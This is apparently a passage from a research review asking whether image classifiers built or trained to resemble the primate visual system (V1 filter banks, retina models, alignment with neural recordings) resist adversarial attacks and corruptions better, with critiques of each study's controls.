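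Adversarial training plausibly leaves this gap because it constrains a network's answers only near the training photographs. Training with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 teaches a network to keep labeling a photograph of a lion "lion" after a faint perturbation. It doesn't teach the network how to label an image halfway between a lion and a race car, though people agree about many such images. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each category look like, not only the mapping from image to label. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better than ordinary ones did on digits and CIFAR10, but no one has yet tested them in this way on ImageNet.

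## Does training a network to resemble the brain make it robust?

Several teams have built a model of part of the visual system into a network, or trained a network to copy neural recordings, and then tested how hard it is to fool. This reverses the usual experiment, in which researchers make a network robust and then compare it with the brain.

Most of these networks are harder to fool than standard ones, for several possible reasons. The network may have learned the brain's geometry, meaning which images the brain treats as alike. The brain data may have smoothed the network's input, removing the fine detail that attacks exploit. Or the data may have acted as a regulariser, an extra constraint that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely. Only the first explanation would mean that robustness and likeness to the brain share a cause.

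### A fixed model of V1

The correlation between robustness and V1 predictivity, which Kong and colleagues also found, led Dapello, Marques and colleagues to put their bank of V1-like filters at the front of ordinary networks. In ResNet50, the V1 model replaces the layers before the first block:

1. At each of 56 by 56 positions, 512 fixed filters respond to stripes in one colour channel. Half behave like simple cells and half like complex cells.
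2. Each unit's response gets random noise with a variance equal to the response, because V1 spike counts vary about as much as their mean. The average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.57, larger than the response itself.
3. A trained layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of ResNet50 expects, and the network then trains on ImageNet in the usual way.

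Dapello and colleagues attacked the whole network with projected gradient descent, averaging ten gradients at each step to keep the noise from weakening the attack. The l-infinity limits ran from a quarter of one brightness step to a full step of 1/255, and the l2 limits from 0.15 to 0.6. They also tested common corruptions such as blur, fog and heavy compression. The last row of the table is calculated from the changes they report.

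| ResNet50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity limit of 4/255 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| With the V1 model | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |
| With the V1 model but no noise | 74.3 | 20.5 | 41.5 |

The V1 model seems to match adversarial training against weak attacks, with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. The strongest l-infinity attack tested was only a quarter of the limit used in the adversarial training. Under these attacks, the network with the V1 model fell 21 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 10 for the adversarially trained network, so the adversarially trained network would probably be more accurate under stronger attacks. Dapello and colleagues concede that adversarial training is still the strongest defence against the kind of attack used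 in training.

Most of the gain depends on the noise. Without it, the V1 model improves accuracy under attack by only about four points. Yet the model predicts V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, so its V1 score can't explain its robustness. The filters also contribute, because adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 gave less than half of the full improvement across attacks and corruptions. Training with noise made the later layers learn more robust features, in addition to any interference with the attack itself. When Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during both the attack and the test, more than half of the gain in accuracy under attack remained.

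Drawing the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in V1, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack (a change of 0.4 ± 0.8 points). The proportions matter more for corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports that the same change reduced robustness to corruptions by 8.72% in relative terms.

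Removing the filters for fine stripes lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.7, so extra smoothing did not help either. Removing the complex cells lowered accuracy under attack by 4.5 points but did not change clean accuracy. The complex-cell result is the clearest sign that a feature of V1 other than noise makes the network harder to fool.

### A model of the retina

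In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception* (2026), Yue, Zhang and colleagues simulated an earlier stage of vision, the retina. They modelled it as a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel, joined by gap junctions. These channels let current flow directly between neighbouring cells, which evens out differences between them. They passed greyscale CIFAR10 images through this fixed filter before feeding them to ResNet50, VGG19 or Inception V3.

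The three networks had accuracies of 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6% under a projected gradient descent attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.03, about 8/255. Training on images with random black and white pixels raised these to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%. Accuracy without an attack was about 89%.

These figures greatly overstate the networks' robustness, because Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations without taking the filter into account. When they rewrote the filter so that gradients could pass through it, the attacks succeeded and the gain disappeared. The original results already gave reason to doubt the gain, because after training with random pixels, ResNet50 was more accurate under projected gradient descent than under the single-step attack (83.1% against 75.7%), even though the single-step attack is weaker and was limited to perturbations half as large.

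Yue and colleagues argue that the defence is still realistic because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker needs only a good model of how the retina responds. The experiment therefore shows that smoothing can hide a network's weaknesses from a careless attack, but it gives no evidence that a retina makes a network robust.

### Copying recordings from V1

Other teams keep the architecture and change the training. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, examined two such networks. One was a ResNet18 trained on greyscale CIFAR10 images, with a penalty that pushed it to represent pairs of images as similarly as mouse V1 does. The other was a VGG19 trained on greyscale Tiny ImageNet images and also trained to predict the responses of monkey V1 neurons. For each test image, they searched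 for the smallest l-infinity perturbation that produced a chosen wrong answer.

| Network | Average smallest perturbation, ordinary training | With V1 data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, mouse V1 | 1.34/255 | 3.09/255 |
| VGG19, monkey V1 | 1.93/255 | 2.64/255 |

These gains are smaller than those from adversarial training. Attacks limited to 2.89/255 succeeded on half of the images for the mouse-trained network. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly at a limit of 8/255, even though any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

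Li and colleagues attribute much of the gain to a preference for coarse patterns. They combined the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another, and found that the mouse-trained network was more likely than the ordinary one to label the hybrid by its coarse part. Mouse vision is very blurry. The typical V1 neuron prefers about 2.7 stripe cycles across the images in the mouse experiment, compared with about 16 across those in the monkey experiment.

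Li and colleagues put a fixed blurring layer in front of a ResNet18. Without any neural data, this made the network about as robust as other publicly available robust CIFAR10 networks. They computed their attacks through the blurring layer, so the result doesn't have the flaw in the retina experiment. Smoothing can therefore produce this kind of robustness without any likeness to the brain.

A shift toward coarse features explains the monkey data less completely. After the VGG19 was trained on monkey V1, it took 37% larger perturbations to fool it, but their spatial frequencies hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not coarse.

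### Random data in place of recordings

If a network benefits from the brain's geometry, replacing the brain recordings used in training with random numbers should remove the benefit. Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*. They trained CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network whose layers correspond to V1, V2, V4 and IT, to classify CIFAR100 photographs. During the first 10 of 100 passes through the data, a penalty also pushed the similarities between its V1 layer's responses to 270 natural images towards those recorded in monkey V1. With the penalty, the network classified new photographs more accurately and lost less accuracy when some training labels were wrong.

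They then replaced each image's V1 response with 39 random numbers that had the same mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) as the recordings. The random data improved performance too, even though they contained no information about the images.

The arithmetic of the penalty suggests why. Federer and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between two response vectors. For independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine between two different images is on average about

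μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.339) = 0.42

Training toward the random target therefore pushes the network to keep its responses to every pair of images moderately different, with only chance variation between pairs. This is a generic constraint against responding similarly to all images. Consistent with this, activations in the V1 layer varied more as Federer and colleagues gave the real V1 data more weight.

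Given this control, a gain from V1 data is evidence for brain-like geometry only if it exceeds the gain from matched random data. But Federer and colleagues measured accuracy and tolerance of wrong labels and did not attack their networks, so the control doesn't show that random data would reproduce the gains in adversarial robustness that Li and colleagues found. Penalties that impose a V1-like spectrum on a network, without using any recordings, also make small networks somewhat harder to fool.

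### Aligning V1, V4 and IT together

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, asked whether later visual areas provide something that random data cannot. They trained CORnet-Z on CIFAR100 while aligning three of its layers with macaque recordings from 166 V1 neurons, 88 V4 sites and 168 IT sites. They compared three alignment methods:

- Deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA) passes the network's and the neurons' responses through small trained networks and maximises the correlation between the results.
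- InfoNCE makes the network's response to an image more similar to the neural response to that image than to the neural responses to other images.
- VICReg pulls matching responses together while keeping each feature variable and discouraging features that duplicate one another.

They trained each version from ten random starting points and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, but not on adversarial attacks. After correction for multiple tests, VICReg beat the unaligned network on four corruptions (contrast, saturation, fog and frost) and DCCA on none. In the detailed results, InfoNCE beat it only on contrast, although the number given in the abstract is two. When Jain and colleagues used DCCA to align one area at a time, only aligning IT helped, and only for two corruptions.

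As a control, Jain and colleagues shuffled the recordings so that the neural responses no longer matched the images. Shuffling made DCCA much worse on every corruption and VICReg worse on nine of the 19, but had no effect on InfoNCE. They conclude that the gains from VICReg reflect the neural data and not only random regularisation.

With DCCA, networks aligned to the real recordings did no better than unaligned ones, so that result shows only that aligning a network to the wrong responses does harm. The best evidence for a benefit from brain data comes from VICReg on contrast, fog and frost, where networks aligned to the real recordings did better than both unaligned networks and those aligned to shuffled data. Smoothing probably doesn't explain these gains, because Li and colleagues class all three corruptions as low-frequency, and their own V1-trained networks improved most on high-frequency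 noise.

The gains are narrow, though, and the network classifies only about 45% of clean images correctly. Robustness to corruptions is also weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In the ResNet50 comparison above, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 36 points and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 6.

### Aligning late stages with higher visual areas

Two other experiments did test attacks on networks aligned with higher visual areas. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) took CORnet-S, a deeper network of the same family already trained on ImageNet, and trained its late layers to match macaque IT recordings, with CKA as the similarity measure. According to Jain and colleagues, the network became more similar to IT in animals and images left out of the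 training, harder to fool, and closer to people in its behaviour. Jain and colleagues suspect that the pictures, which showed single objects from ten categories on plain backgrounds, had a strong regularising effect.

Given the sensitivity of IT sites reported in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, a network that copied IT perfectly would probably be no harder to fool than a strongly trained robust network.

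The most thorough controls come from experiments with human brain scans. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes ResNet18 networks that learned to classify photographs while matching the responses of one area of the human visual cortex. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven of these networks, guided by areas from V1 to the much later temporal-occipital area (TO). It summarises each network's accuracy under attacks with l-infinity limits from 1/255 to 7/255, a range that includes the limits common in adversarial training on ImageNet. Guidance from later areas improved robustness more, and TO improved it most. Networks guided by random signals, or by responses to the wrong images, were less robust.

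Shao and colleagues then tested smoothing directly. The more robust guided networks relied more on very coarse patterns, below 3.5 cycles per image, and on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles that people use to recognise objects. Across the guided and control networks, reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness. To test whether relying on these bands caused the gain, Shao and colleagues trained new networks on images with the structure outside a chosen band scrambled.

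| Band left intact in some training images | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| Middle band | Lower |
| Coarse patterns | Little change or a modest gain |
| Middle band in some images, coarse patterns in others | Lower |

The networks trained towards coarse patterns shifted their preference for those patterns much further than the brain-guided networks did, but they gained less robustness and became barely more similar to the human visual cortex. A preference for coarse patterns therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of brain guidance, at least in these networks. This also weakens the case for smoothing as a general explanation, although building a blurring layer into a network is different from training it on altered images.

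The results of Shao and colleagues come closest to showing that brain-like geometry produces robustness, because neither smoothing nor random regularisation reproduced the gain. But they don't isolate what is specific to the brain. Responses in late visual areas cluster strongly by category, and giving networks only the coarse geometry of the human responses broadly reproduced the benefit. Guidance from TO may therefore work by giving the network information about which categories resemble one another. Shuffling the images can't rule this out, because it destroys that information along with everything else.

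A stricter control would guide the same ResNet18 with similarities from another source, such as written descriptions of the photographs or a different standard network. If that made the network just as robust, the benefit would come from a sensible arrangement of categories, which a network can learn without brain data.
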